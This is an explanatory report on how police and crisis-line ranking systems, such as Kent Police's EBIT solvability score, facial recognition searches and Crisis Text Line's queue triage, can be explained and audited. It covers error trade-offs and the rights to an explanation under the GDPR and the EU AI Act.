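# Explainability and auditability of AI systems used in policing and crisis-line triage

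## What the systems do and who is affected by them

Police forces and crisis lines receive more reports, calls and messages than their staff can handle at once, and some now use software to help decide what staff look at first. The software may score a burglary report for its chance of being solved, a face for its likeness to a custody photograph, or a text message for signs that its sender is about to attempt suicide. A ranking system is software that scores cases, people, images or messages and orders them for human attention. Its explainability is how well someone can explain why it gave a particular result. Its auditability is how well an outsider can check the system, and the way staff use it, against a stated standard. Both matter most to suspects, victims and callers in distress, who did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

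### From a record to an action

The technology varies widely between systems, but the steps are nearly the same. A model turns a record into a score. Sometimes the model is a rule that a person wrote, but more often now it is a learned model, whose internal numbers came from training on past data. The organisation then either sets a threshold score above which staff act on a case or move it up the queue, or sorts all cases by score and has staff work down from the top until the shift ends. In a sorted list, the cut-off depends on the workload, so a case with the same score may get attention on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Finally, a person opens an investigation, sends an ambulance or answers a message.

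A solvability score estimates how likely an investigation of a reported crime is to identify an offender, based on facts such as whether a witness can name anyone. A police force can use the score to assign investigators to promising reports and close the others early. Kent Police, in south-east England, have used such a tool.

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template and compares that template with others in a database to get a similarity score, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. When police have a picture from CCTV or a phone, they search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and the software returns a list of the most similar images. An operator verifies any match before passing it to investigators. Live systems, which scan passers-by, instead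 disregard scores below a threshold, which in some police systems is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In both cases, officers receive a lead, meaning information that points towards a person or line of enquiry but is not itself proof. It still needs corroboration, which is evidence that does not depend on the system that produced the lead.

AI systems also help emergency dispatchers decide which patient should get an ambulance first. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, covering situations in which two or more low-priority patients were waiting for one free ambulance. Their model used 2,367 variables, mostly words from free-text notes and answers to the nurses' structured questions. It estimated the chance of four outcomes, such as an abnormal first assessment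 by the ambulance crew, and combined them into one score using weights the researchers chose. The dispatcher's screen marked the patient at highest risk, and the dispatcher decided after conferring with the nurses. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient (as measured later by vital signs, with ties counting as correct) in 68.3% of situations with the marking and 62.5% without it. This gain is modest and uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63 and the team stopped before reaching its planned sample. Such trials are rare; the scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* counted one randomised trial among five studies of dispatch support.

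Police have run similar experiments in call handling. The BBC's *Should AI play an ever-growing role in tackling crime?* reported on a three-month trial at Humberside Police of software that analysed the transcript and audio of domestic abuse calls and scored each call low, medium or high. The trial was not yet in a live setting. A high score meant an officer had to be at the scene within five or ten minutes.

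### Crisis Text Line's queue

The fourth system performs triage on a queue of text messages, deciding the order in which people waiting for help are served. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text, has written more openly than most about how its queue works. Its July 2017 post, *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, begins with the method the organisation used at its launch in 2013. Staff listed 50 words, chosen mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any of them appeared in a texter's opening messages, the conversation moved to the top of the queue and turned orange on the counsellors' screens.

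Anyone could explain that system and see how it went wrong. It moved the message "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the top, but not "I am walking towards the bridge."

The replacement was a learned model. Engineers collected the opening messages of past texters whom counsellors had classed as high-risk in a survey after the conversation. They then used pointwise mutual information to measure whether each word or phrase was more closely associated with high-risk conversations or with the rest. This measure compares how often a phrase and a risk level occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In a hypothetical example, if a phrase appears in 1% of all conversations but 5% of high-risk ones, the ratio is 5, and the pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of that ratio. A phrase can score high even if no staff member would have thought to list it.

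On a sample of over 45,000 new conversations, Crisis Text Line reported 90.2% accuracy, 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. The new model flagged "I feel like just driving off the bridge" and stopped prioritising texters who were grieving for a friend's suicide. These are the organisation's own figures, and they are hard to assess because the post gives no absolute error rates and accuracy can be misleadingly high for any system that looks for something uncommon. If 10% of texters were at imminent risk (an invented number), software that never flagged anybody would be right 90% of the time. The miss rate, which measures the more dangerous error, also fell much less than false alarms did.

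A follow-up, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, describes the queue during a surge in December 2017. By then the model was an ensemble of deep neural networks, meaning several large learned models working together. The organisation said that it identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, which leaves about one in seven unflagged, and that staff could serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Within about five years, the ranking had gone from using a list that a volunteer could read in a minute to using networks that nobody can read in any ordinary sense. If the organisation's figures are right, the change left texters in danger better off.

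Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 17 April 2026, has one sentence on automated triage, which says that automated processes may help set the order in which texters reach a volunteer, "based upon the urgency of your crisis". It gives no model, threshold or error rate, though a privacy policy might not be expected to include them. Crisis Text Line's undated statement *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* calls the triage algorithm "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk, but does not define "effective". Humans still do the counselling, and the organisation's *Code of Conduct* forbids any use of third-party AI in connection with texter conversations.

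### Why organisations rank, and what the alternative costs

High demand makes automated triage attractive to crisis lines. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports more than 1.5 million requests for support in 2025, its highest year, and some 700,000 volunteer hours. That averages a little under half an hour of volunteer time per request, though requests do not arrive evenly. The American National Suicide Prevention Lifeline has fared worse. In 2020 it could respond to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, according to figures cited in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023).

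According to the British government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, published in August 2026, the police non-emergency number receives 20 million calls a year, of which about four million are meant for some other body. A new system matches the caller's reason for ringing to a set of likely reasons and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins the queue. Unlike most people ranked by AI systems, callers hear how the system has understood them and must accept or reject it.

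The obvious alternative to triage is to serve people in the order they arrive, which Crisis Text Line's *Data Philosophy* says most crisis lines do. Everyone understands this rule, and nobody needs a model to explain why they are still waiting, but it gives a person who has taken an overdose no priority over a person who has had a bad week. In the Mack Institute interview *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling*, the founder of Crisis Text Line compared her queue to a hospital emergency room, where a patient with a gunshot wound goes straight in and one with a sprained ankle might wait an hour.

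Swaminathan and colleagues give some idea of how much answering messages in order of arrival can delay help. They built a system for Cerebral, an American online mental health company whose patients sometimes send crisis messages through the same chat they use to reschedule appointments. Before the system, responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average. In October 2022, with the system running, the daily median time until a crisis specialist had triaged a flagged message was between 8 and 13 minutes. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because this before-and-after comparison sets an average against a median, and most of the paper's authors list Cerebral as an affiliation, but only a very large distortion could explain the whole gain.

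Call queues can leave some people worse off even when no system scores the callers. The College of Policing note *QueueBuster call-back for 101 calls* describes a system that lets callers hang up and keep their place in the queue. Some other forces put call-backs in a separate queue or gave them lower priority, so people who chose a call-back there, including victims, may have had worse service than those who stayed on the line.

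Ranking does not add staff, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people are waiting, two counsellors are free and every conversation takes 40 minutes. Served in order, the tenth person waits 160 minutes. If software moves that person to the front, they are served immediately, but four of the other nine each wait 40 minutes longer, so the total waiting time is unchanged. Almost anyone would accept this trade if the tenth person were in danger, but if the software flagged them by mistake, four people have waited longer because of the error and will probably never find out.

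### Who bears the errors

A mistaken flag is called a false positive. The opposite error is a missed case, which the system ranks too low even though it needs attention.

A false positive in facial recognition affects one identifiable person. POST reports that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. With a solvability score, the main concern is the missed case, which harms a victim whose report the police close although an investigator could have found the offender. This error tends to go unnoticed, because without an investigation nobody learns that the score was wrong. In a crisis queue, the missed case is a caller or texter in danger who is left waiting. This error can also go unrecorded, because if a texter gives up before a counsellor answers, there is no conversation for the counsellor to mark as high-risk.

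Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so somebody has to decide how many false positives one missed case is worth. Swaminathan and colleagues made this choice openly. They asked six people (clinicians, business leaders and data scientists) how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one real crisis, and after discussion the group settled on 20. If a message has probability $p$ of being a real crisis, ignoring it then has an expected loss of $20p$ and flagging it an expected loss of $1-p$. Flagging is better when $20p > 1-p$, which puts the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.048. The threshold in use was lower, at 0.01. In October 2022 about a third of the messages the system flagged were false alarms, and it missed between 2% and 3% of the real crises.

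The list of people consulted includes no patients. This may matter little at Cerebral, where a false alarm mainly took up a specialist's time. It would matter a good deal in policing, where a false positive harms a suspect and a missed case harms a victim, and neither has any reason to accept the police's decision about how many false positives to tolerate for each missed case avoided.

### Four different things to ask for

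People harmed by a ranking often ask for "transparency", which can mean at least four things.

An explanation tells people why a system produced a result, but it can be complete and true even when the result is wrong. The 2013 word list moved a texter who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the front of the queue because the message contained the word "suicidal".

Traceability means being able to establish what happened and in what order. In the Swedish ambulance trial, the server stored a risk score for every patient, even when the dispatcher did not see it, and the dispatch logs show who was assigned an ambulance first. Spangler and colleagues could reconstruct each decision from those records, but the sequence alone would not explain why the model had put one patient above another.

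A system is auditable if an outsider can check it. The Swedish team published its source code. Researchers in Copenhagen tested software that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls, but its details are proprietary and the researchers did not disclose them, according to *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*. In a randomised trial, dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest no better with the software, and an outsider cannot examine it to find out why.

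Accountability concerns who must answer and what consequences follow. In the process that POST describes, a company supplies the software, an operator verifies the match and an investigating officer receives it. Even a flawless explanation of the similarity score would not settle which of them owes an answer to the man arrested in January 2026, or whether he can expect an apology, compensation or a change in practice.

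In practice, a system can have some of these four without the others, which leaves some room for systems that nobody can fully explain. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper also lists the opacity of complex models among the main obstacles to auditing, so auditability is only partly independent of transparency. Still, an auditor who could not interpret a crisis line's model at all could use the line's logs and its counsellors' later risk assessments to count how many texters in danger had waited behind people who were not.

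## What an explanation of a ranking has to contain

A case's rank depends on its own score and on every other case in the queue. Explaining the score therefore answers only part of the question when someone asks why they had to wait.

### One score, two different waits

In an invented example, three people, A, B and C, text a crisis line at almost the same moment, and software scores their messages 0.90, 0.62 and 0.58 for risk. One counsellor comes free every 10 minutes, starting at minute 0, and answers whoever has the highest score of those still waiting. A gets an answer at minute 0, B at minute 10 and C at minute 20. If C had sent the same message when nobody else was waiting, it would still have scored 0.58, but a counsellor would have answered at once.

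With this staffing, C waits $w = 10n$ minutes, where $n$ is the number of people counsellors answer before C. An explanation of why the model gave C's message 0.58 might correctly identify particular words, but it would contain neither the 10 nor the $n$. The 10 comes from the staff rota, and $n$ depends on other people's messages, including some sent after C's. If texter D writes at minute 12 and scores 0.70, D gets the counsellor at minute 20 and C waits until minute 30. If someone scoring above 0.58 writes in every ten-minute interval, C never gets an answer.

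The ranking also depends on the sorting rule. Suppose C had written a minute before B, and the crisis line treated all scores between 0.5 and 0.7 as equal and answered people in that band in order of arrival. C would then go second and B third. This rule might be better, since a gap of 0.04 could easily be smaller than the model's error. But somebody at the crisis line has to choose between the two rules, and studying the model won't show why they chose as they did.

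A full explanation of C's wait therefore has to include the score, the competing cases, the capacity, the sorting rule and the manager who set that rule. It has to name the manager because C can complain to them, and only they can give the reasons for the rule.

A score may depend on the output of earlier systems, so an explanation has to cover those too. Lawal, in *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection*, reports on an event held by PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, where participants worried about "chaining", in which one system's output feeds another and the errors compound. For example, if speech recognition software transcribes a call and a second program scores the transcript, a misheard word could lower the score, and an explanation that starts from the transcript would miss the cause.

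In a facial recognition search, a rank without a score can mislead. Someone comes first in a search of stored police images even if the offender's face is not among them, so the closest match may be an innocent man who does not look much like the offender. An investigator also needs his score and the scores of the runners-up. In a hypothetical search where he scored 0.71 and the next two men scored 0.70, the investigator would have little reason to suspect him more than the other two.

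### What each recipient can use

A counsellor or police officer has to decide quickly how much to rely on a result, so they need to know whether it is reliable for this particular message or photograph. An overall accuracy figure helps only a little. A specific warning would help more, for example that the software tends to underrate very short messages, or that the CCTV still is darker than the images in the supplier's tests. A mark on the screen, like the one in the Swedish ambulance trial, is quick to read but on its own gives a dispatcher no grounds for overruling it.

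A suspect needs an explanation that gives him something to contest. If police arrest a man after a facial recognition match, the photograph they searched with, his score, the other candidates on the list and the name of the operator who verified the match will help him much more than an account of how a neural network measures faces. He might show that the photograph was too blurred to use, or that another candidate lives next door to the crime scene. He also needs to know what other evidence police had against him, because a weak match matters less if they found his fingerprints at the scene.

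Victims and callers want to know why nobody helped them. For a burglary victim whose case the police closed, the most useful explanation may be a counterfactual one, which states what change in the input would have changed the result. A victim who reads "We would have assigned an investigator if a witness could name someone" learns what went wrong and what might reopen the case. The crisis line could tell C that two people were ahead and that one counsellor came free every ten minutes. It is less clear whether C would also want to see the 0.58. A person in distress could read it as a judgement that their suffering was middling, so a crisis line might sensibly offer the figure on request instead of sending it to everyone.

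A court asks whether anyone can test the organisation's account. Testing it requires the software version, input and settings used on the day of the ranking, which is one reason logging duties matter. It also requires error rates from conditions similar to those of the case. How much of this a defendant can see depends on disclosure rules.

The broader question for the public is whether the rule should exist. Explanations of individual rankings are nearly useless for answering it. People need aggregate figures on how long texters in each score band waited, how many texters in danger waited behind others who were not, and how many extra counsellors the money spent on the software would have paid for. Public registers of such systems can supply some of these figures.

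No single document will serve all of these people. An expert needs a file detailed enough to rerun a facial search, which would overwhelm a caller who needs two sentences. Texters can read in Crisis Text Line's privacy policy that urgency may help set the order. That works reasonably well as a first notice to someone about to send a message, but it doesn't explain a particular wait, since C would read the same thing on a busy night and in a quiet hour.

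### Explaining a result and defending a rule

The rule "highest score first" completely explains why B went before C, but it doesn't show that a crisis line should use that rule. Similarly, Swaminathan and colleagues calculated a threshold for crisis messages from a tolerance of 20 false alarms for each missed crisis, but the calculation doesn't show that 20 is the right number. Good records may be enough to explain an output, which means establishing what caused it. Justifying the policy behind it means giving reasons for the rule, comparing it with the alternatives and saying who is worse off under it.

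An organisation can explain a ranking without being able to justify it, or the reverse. If a police force investigated burglaries in order of the value of the stolen goods, the rule would be easy to explain but hard to justify, because poor households would always come last. A crisis line, on the other hand, might have strong evidence that a network nobody can interpret finds more of the texters who are in danger than any readable rule does. The line could then make a good case for using the network without being able to explain any of its scores.

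Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, separates the legitimacy of an outcome from that of the procedure and of the structure, where structure includes who sets a system's objectives. Ahn's example is hiring software that recommends applicants from different groups at equal rates but gives them no way to correct a mistake. The paper is conceptual and has no data on deployed systems, but the distinction applies easily to a queue. C might accept the order the counsellors answered in and still object that no texter had any say in the rule.

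Organisations risk answering an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, a victim asks why the police do not investigate burglaries without witnesses, and the police reply, accurately, that her report did not mention a witness, which she already knew.

### What organisations may hold back

Organisations have some good reasons for withholding detail, one of which is to prevent gaming. If a crisis line published the words that raise a score, a texter could type them to jump the queue, making others wait longer. This argument is stronger when people control more of the input. It is reasonable for crisis lines because texters choose their own words. It is weaker for a solvability score, because offenders control less of the input and burglars presumably already know that witnesses make a case easier to solve.

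Another reason is confidentiality. The full explanation of C's wait involves A and B, who wrote to the line in confidence. Telling C that two people scored higher reveals almost nothing about them, but showing C their messages would seriously breach that confidence. In a live investigation, the reasons for a suspect's high score might also reveal that police are monitoring a phone or have spoken to a particular witness.

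These are reasons to withhold particular facts from particular people, so the explanation can vary with who receives it. The public can know the system's purpose, the sorting rule, the error rates and the name of the responsible official. C can know the facts about C's own message and place in the queue. A court or an independent auditor can see everything, including the messages from A and B, under a duty of confidence. If an explanation would damage a live investigation, the police can give it to the suspect once that risk has passed.

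The weak point of a layered explanation is that C has to trust whoever sees the confidential part. If that body has no technical staff, or no power to order a change, the layered explanation protects C little better than withholding that part from everyone. Delay also makes an explanation less useful, since a suspect who learns about a weak match only after months in custody has lost most of the benefit.

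### The right to an explanation in data protection law

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the fullest account of what that explanation must contain. It interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

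The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to suffice, but the complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining it. For profiling like this, the Court added, a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

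The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must report what really produced the output rather than tell a plausible story that fits the result. But CK could not check whether the company's explanation did this. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that the company should also hand over other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify its account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give CK a direct right to other people's data. If a company believes that the explanation contains such data or trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot simply rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This arrangement resembles the layered explanation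 described above, with a judge or regulator given access to the confidential layer.

The judgment fits a queue less well because it concerned a credit assessment, where applicants do not compete with each other as people waiting for a counsellor do. A truthful counterfactual for C is that a score above 0.62 would have brought an answer at minute 10, and a score above 0.90 an answer at minute 0. This leaves out that a second counsellor on the same schedule would have halved C's wait with no change to C's message. The duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" plausibly covers the sorting rule. It is an open question whether the duty also covers staffing and competing cases, which the Court did not need to consider in a case about a phone contract.

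The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, though the Court has read this generously. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A counsellor who always answers the top message draws strongly on the score in the ordinary sense of the words. A crisis line in the EU could therefore owe its texters an explanation if a court extended the reasoning beyond contracts and accepted that a long wait has a similarly significant effect on a person in danger.

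When police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, a separate law applies, Directive (EU) 2016/680, often called the Law Enforcement Directive. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interprets an article of the GDPR, so a suspect cannot simply rely on it against a police force. A directive also takes effect through each country's own legislation, so suspects in Vienna and Madrid have to start from different laws.

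### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also contains a right to an explanation. In the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, *Article 86* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of how the AI system contributed to a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, must provide them, so a suspect or caller can go to the police force or crisis line rather than the supplier. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

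Article 86 omits the word "solely", so it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a score, which include most decisions in policing and crisis-line triage. But its requirements are vaguer than those of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A crisis line could hardly describe the main elements of C's wait without mentioning that other people were ahead, but the article does not expressly require it to disclose the staffing level or say who chose the sorting rule.

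The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only to the extent that the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation. It should therefore be most useful against the police, but EU or national law can also create exceptions to it, and policing is an obvious candidate. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act already defines "sensitive operational data" as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force that wants to refuse an explanation will probably argue that giving one would reveal such data.

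### Which systems count as high-risk

The right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which is a closed list. The table compares the annex with the systems that police forces and crisis lines use. The last column is an interpretation of the text, since no official ruling covers every row.

| System | Entry in Annex III | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, live or in stored images | 1(a), remote biometric identification | Yes, except checks that a person is who they claim to be |
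| Estimate of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime | 6(a) | Yes |
| Assessment of how reliable a piece of evidence is | 6(c) | Yes |
| Estimate of a person's risk of offending | 6(d) | Yes, if it does not rest solely on profiling |
| Profiling of people during an investigation | 6(e) | Yes |
| Solvability score for a reported crime | None by name | Probably not, unless it also profiles a person |
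| Scoring of emergency calls, or deciding who gets help first | 5(d) | Yes |
| Queue at a charity's crisis line | Possibly 5(d) | Depends mainly on recognition by the state |

The solvability score rates a burglary rather than a person, so a victim whose case the police close may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though the decision affects her.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover, for example, software that picks out life-threatening emergency calls in a queue and alerts the call-taker, who still decides whether to move them up. The Commission treats this software as high-risk because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Human involvement can matter only indirectly, by helping a supplier show that the software does no more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software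 that only transcribes calls and identifies keywords is not high-risk. But if an organisation connects it to a scoring program and their joint output influences a decision, the Commission would assess the two as a single system.

The Act might not cover a crisis line's word list. Its definition of an AI system requires software that "infers" how to produce its output, and a list of 50 words that staff wrote by hand arguably doesn't do that. Crisis Text Line could therefore have had fewer duties for its 2013 list than for the more accurate model that replaced it.

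It is unclear whether a charity's crisis line falls within Annex III. The European Commission lists as high-risk a chatbot that assesses the urgency of chat messages to "emergency mental health services", which is close to what a text line's triage software does. But the draft takes its definition of an emergency call from EU telecommunications law. That definition covers text messages only if the sender is seeking help from the emergency services and the message goes to an answering point run by a public authority or recognised by the member state. A charity could qualify, since member states can recognise private organisations. There is a reasonable argument that a volunteer line without this recognition is outside the Act, although its texters may be in just as much danger. A court could still apply the Act to it under the same entry's wording on emergency healthcare patient triage, if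 the court regarded texters as patients.

The guidelines do not settle this, because they are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on classification. The Act applies to British or American organisations only if they supply a system in the EU or if someone uses its output there, so it would not normally apply to Kent Police ranking burglaries in Kent.

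### When the duties begin

Most of the duties on high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved them to 2 December 2027. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's document, the law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of suppliers and deployers.

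Article 86, in Chapter IX, is not on the list of postponed provisions, so read literally, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But the right covers only decisions that rest on a "high-risk AI system", and Annex III systems are high-risk because of Article 6(2), which is in Chapter III, Section 1. Until December 2027 the right may therefore be in force with no systems for it to apply to. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe the postponement as covering Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations", which is consistent with the later date but does not mention Article 86. A suspect or caller loses nothing by asking for an explanation now, but it is safer to plan around the later date, because a deployer that refuses before then has a serious argument that the right does not yet apply.

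Older systems may have even longer to comply. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, it has moved in line with the new deadline. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs facial recognition software in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to meet the Act's requirements. A private charity that never substantially changes its triage software might never have to meet them, though its texters would keep any right to an explanation they have under the GDPR.

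## Scoring models whose workings can be read

The surest way to explain a score faithfully is to calculate it with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to score. The calculation is then the explanation, so nobody has to reconstruct afterwards what the software did. An interpretable model can still be learned from data if it has few weights and each applies to a fact people would recognise, such as whether a camera recorded the crime.

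### A score anyone can check

Many interpretable scores use logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the total into a probability. In an invented example, a police force uses it to estimate whether it can solve a reported crime. Every report starts at −2.0. CCTV footage adds 0.9, and the force subtracts 0.7 if the victim made the report more than 24 hours after the crime. The total $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of solving the case, so the probability is

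$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A victim who has CCTV footage but waits two days to report the crime scores −2.0 + 0.9 − 0.7 = −1.8, which gives a probability of 0.14. If she had reported it at once, the total would have been −1.1 and the probability 0.25. The force closes cases with a probability below 0.20, so it closes hers only because she reported late.

She can check all of this with a calculator. She can also work out that the threshold corresponds to a total of about −1.39, so her case fell short by 0.41, and any further evidence that added more than that to the total would have kept it open.

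### Kent Police's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool

Kent Police built a real version of such a score, the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT), and launched it across the force in January 2018. It covers minor assaults and public order offences, which are numerous and which police rarely solve. Control-room staff read the report at the end of the preliminary investigation and answer eight yes-or-no questions. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*, published the full formula:

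| Fact about the case | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.758 |
| Named suspect | +3.464 |
| Victim supports prosecution | +2.387 |
| Forensic evidence | +1.904 |
| Report made within 28 days | +1.606 |
| Evidence from police officers | +1.413 |
| CCTV evidence | +0.676 |
| Link to other cases | +0.629 |
| Cooperative witness | +0.380 |

With these weights, outsiders can test cases that Kent Police never discussed. Suppose a victim reports an assault promptly and supports a prosecution, and there is CCTV and a cooperative witness, but nobody can name the attacker. This case scores 0.15, far below the 0.5 threshold for automatic investigation.

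The weights came from Kent's records for 2016, which contained 2,804 solved cases of these kinds and 21,210 unsolved ones. A case counted as solved if it ended in what police call a detection, such as a charge or a caution. The researchers sampled 482 solved and 522 unsolved cases and ignored anything police learned after the preliminary investigation, because the software would not have that information when scoring a new case.

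The researchers also left out who reported the crime and whether the victim had been drinking, although both had some predictive value. They thought that treating drunk victims differently from sober ones would damage the tool's legitimacy. Decisions like this are much easier to make when the weights are visible, and outsiders can question them. For example, the suspect's drinking had stronger statistical support than the victim's in the researchers' first, larger model, but it does not appear in the final formula and the paper gives no specific reason.

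EBIT excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and assaults more serious than common assault. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), Kent also does not use it for crimes involving a vulnerable victim. The 2020 paper describes a weaker safeguard for cases that score too low. The software presents further questions, such as whether the victim has suffered repeated crimes or the suspect is on bail, and certain answers send the case to a supervisor.

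The software then recommends investigation, closure pending further evidence, or a supervisor's review. It stores the score and the answers but does not show the score to the control-room user. An auditor with access to the database could rebuild every recommendation, but the person who handled the case might be unable to tell the victim how close it came to a different recommendation.

### How well EBIT worked

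The researchers tested the formula on 931 other cases from 2016, of which police had solved 139 (15%). EBIT would have sent 289 of the 931 cases to investigators, and police had solved 113 of those (39%).

It would also have rejected 26 of the 139 cases that police had solved, or 19%. McFadzien and colleagues report this as 3% false negatives because they divide by all 931 cases. A supervisor's review, which the test did not include, might have reversed some of these rejections.

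EBIT performed less well in live use. In the first six months of 2018, staff used it 7,947 times and it allocated 3,427 cases for investigation. Police solved 175 of these, or about 5%, a lower rate than for all eligible cases in 2016. According to the paper, changes to recording rules had added many reports without adding detections, which may partly explain the lower rate. Control-room staff may also have answered the questions more generously than the detectives who reviewed the original files. The ranking still had some value, since police solved allocated cases with scores in the top quarter 2.7 times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

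The scores are not true probabilities, however, and the sampling explains much of the gap. Nearly half the cases used to build the formula were solved, compared with 12% of the cases in the records. The standard correction subtracts the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of odds:

$$\ln\left(\frac{482/522}{2804/21210}\right) \approx 1.94$$

This correction lowers a score of 0.67 to 0.22 and the threshold of 0.5 to 0.125, or one chance in eight. In effect, Kent was willing to accept seven fruitless investigations for each solved case. That may be sensible, but a senior officer who saw only "0.5" would not know they were accepting that ratio.

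The evaluation was not independent. McFadzien worked for the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, and the other authors were Kent officers, including the chief constable. The centre says on its undated *Research and Consultancy* page that it has built similar tools for Kent and three other forces.

EBIT's formula is public, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Kent still uses it. Jorgensen and colleagues list it as a deployed example but give no recent figures. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) included it in their survey, *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice*, but warned that some of the tools might no longer be in active use. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) later tried to list police AI in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, using published information and 16 initial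 interviews, but they acknowledge that their list is incomplete. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, police forces had published only two records under the government's transparency standard as of 2025. The standard is not compulsory for them.

### What the weights leave open

Late reporting can decide a case in EBIT, much as it does in the invented example. With no other evidence, a case in which the victim supports prosecution and names the attacker scores 0.67 if she reports within 28 days and 0.29 if she reports later. At the lower score, the case is not automatically investigated, though a supervisor may still order an investigation.

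One reason to count lateness is that a late report may be harder to solve, since witnesses forget and shops delete their recordings. But some victims report late because they fear the attacker or distrust the police, and penalising them for it could make the distrust worse. Someone has to decide whether to count lateness, just as the researchers decided to leave out the victim's drinking.

The weight is also uncertain. Although it is given to three decimal places, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 2.86. If the weight were 0.35 and everything else stayed the same, the same late report would score 0.59 and go to an investigator.

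Past detections also depend partly on how much effort police made. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a force receives 100 prompt reports and 100 late ones, all with CCTV, and solves half the cases it investigates, whether the report was prompt or late. Officers investigate 50 of the prompt reports but only 28 of the late ones, because they assume that late reports are hopeless. They solve 25 of the prompt cases and 14 of the late ones. Logistic regression on these records would give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.14, as in the example above, and a penalty for lateness of about 0.7. The calculation would be correct, even though lateness had made no difference to whether police could solve a case.

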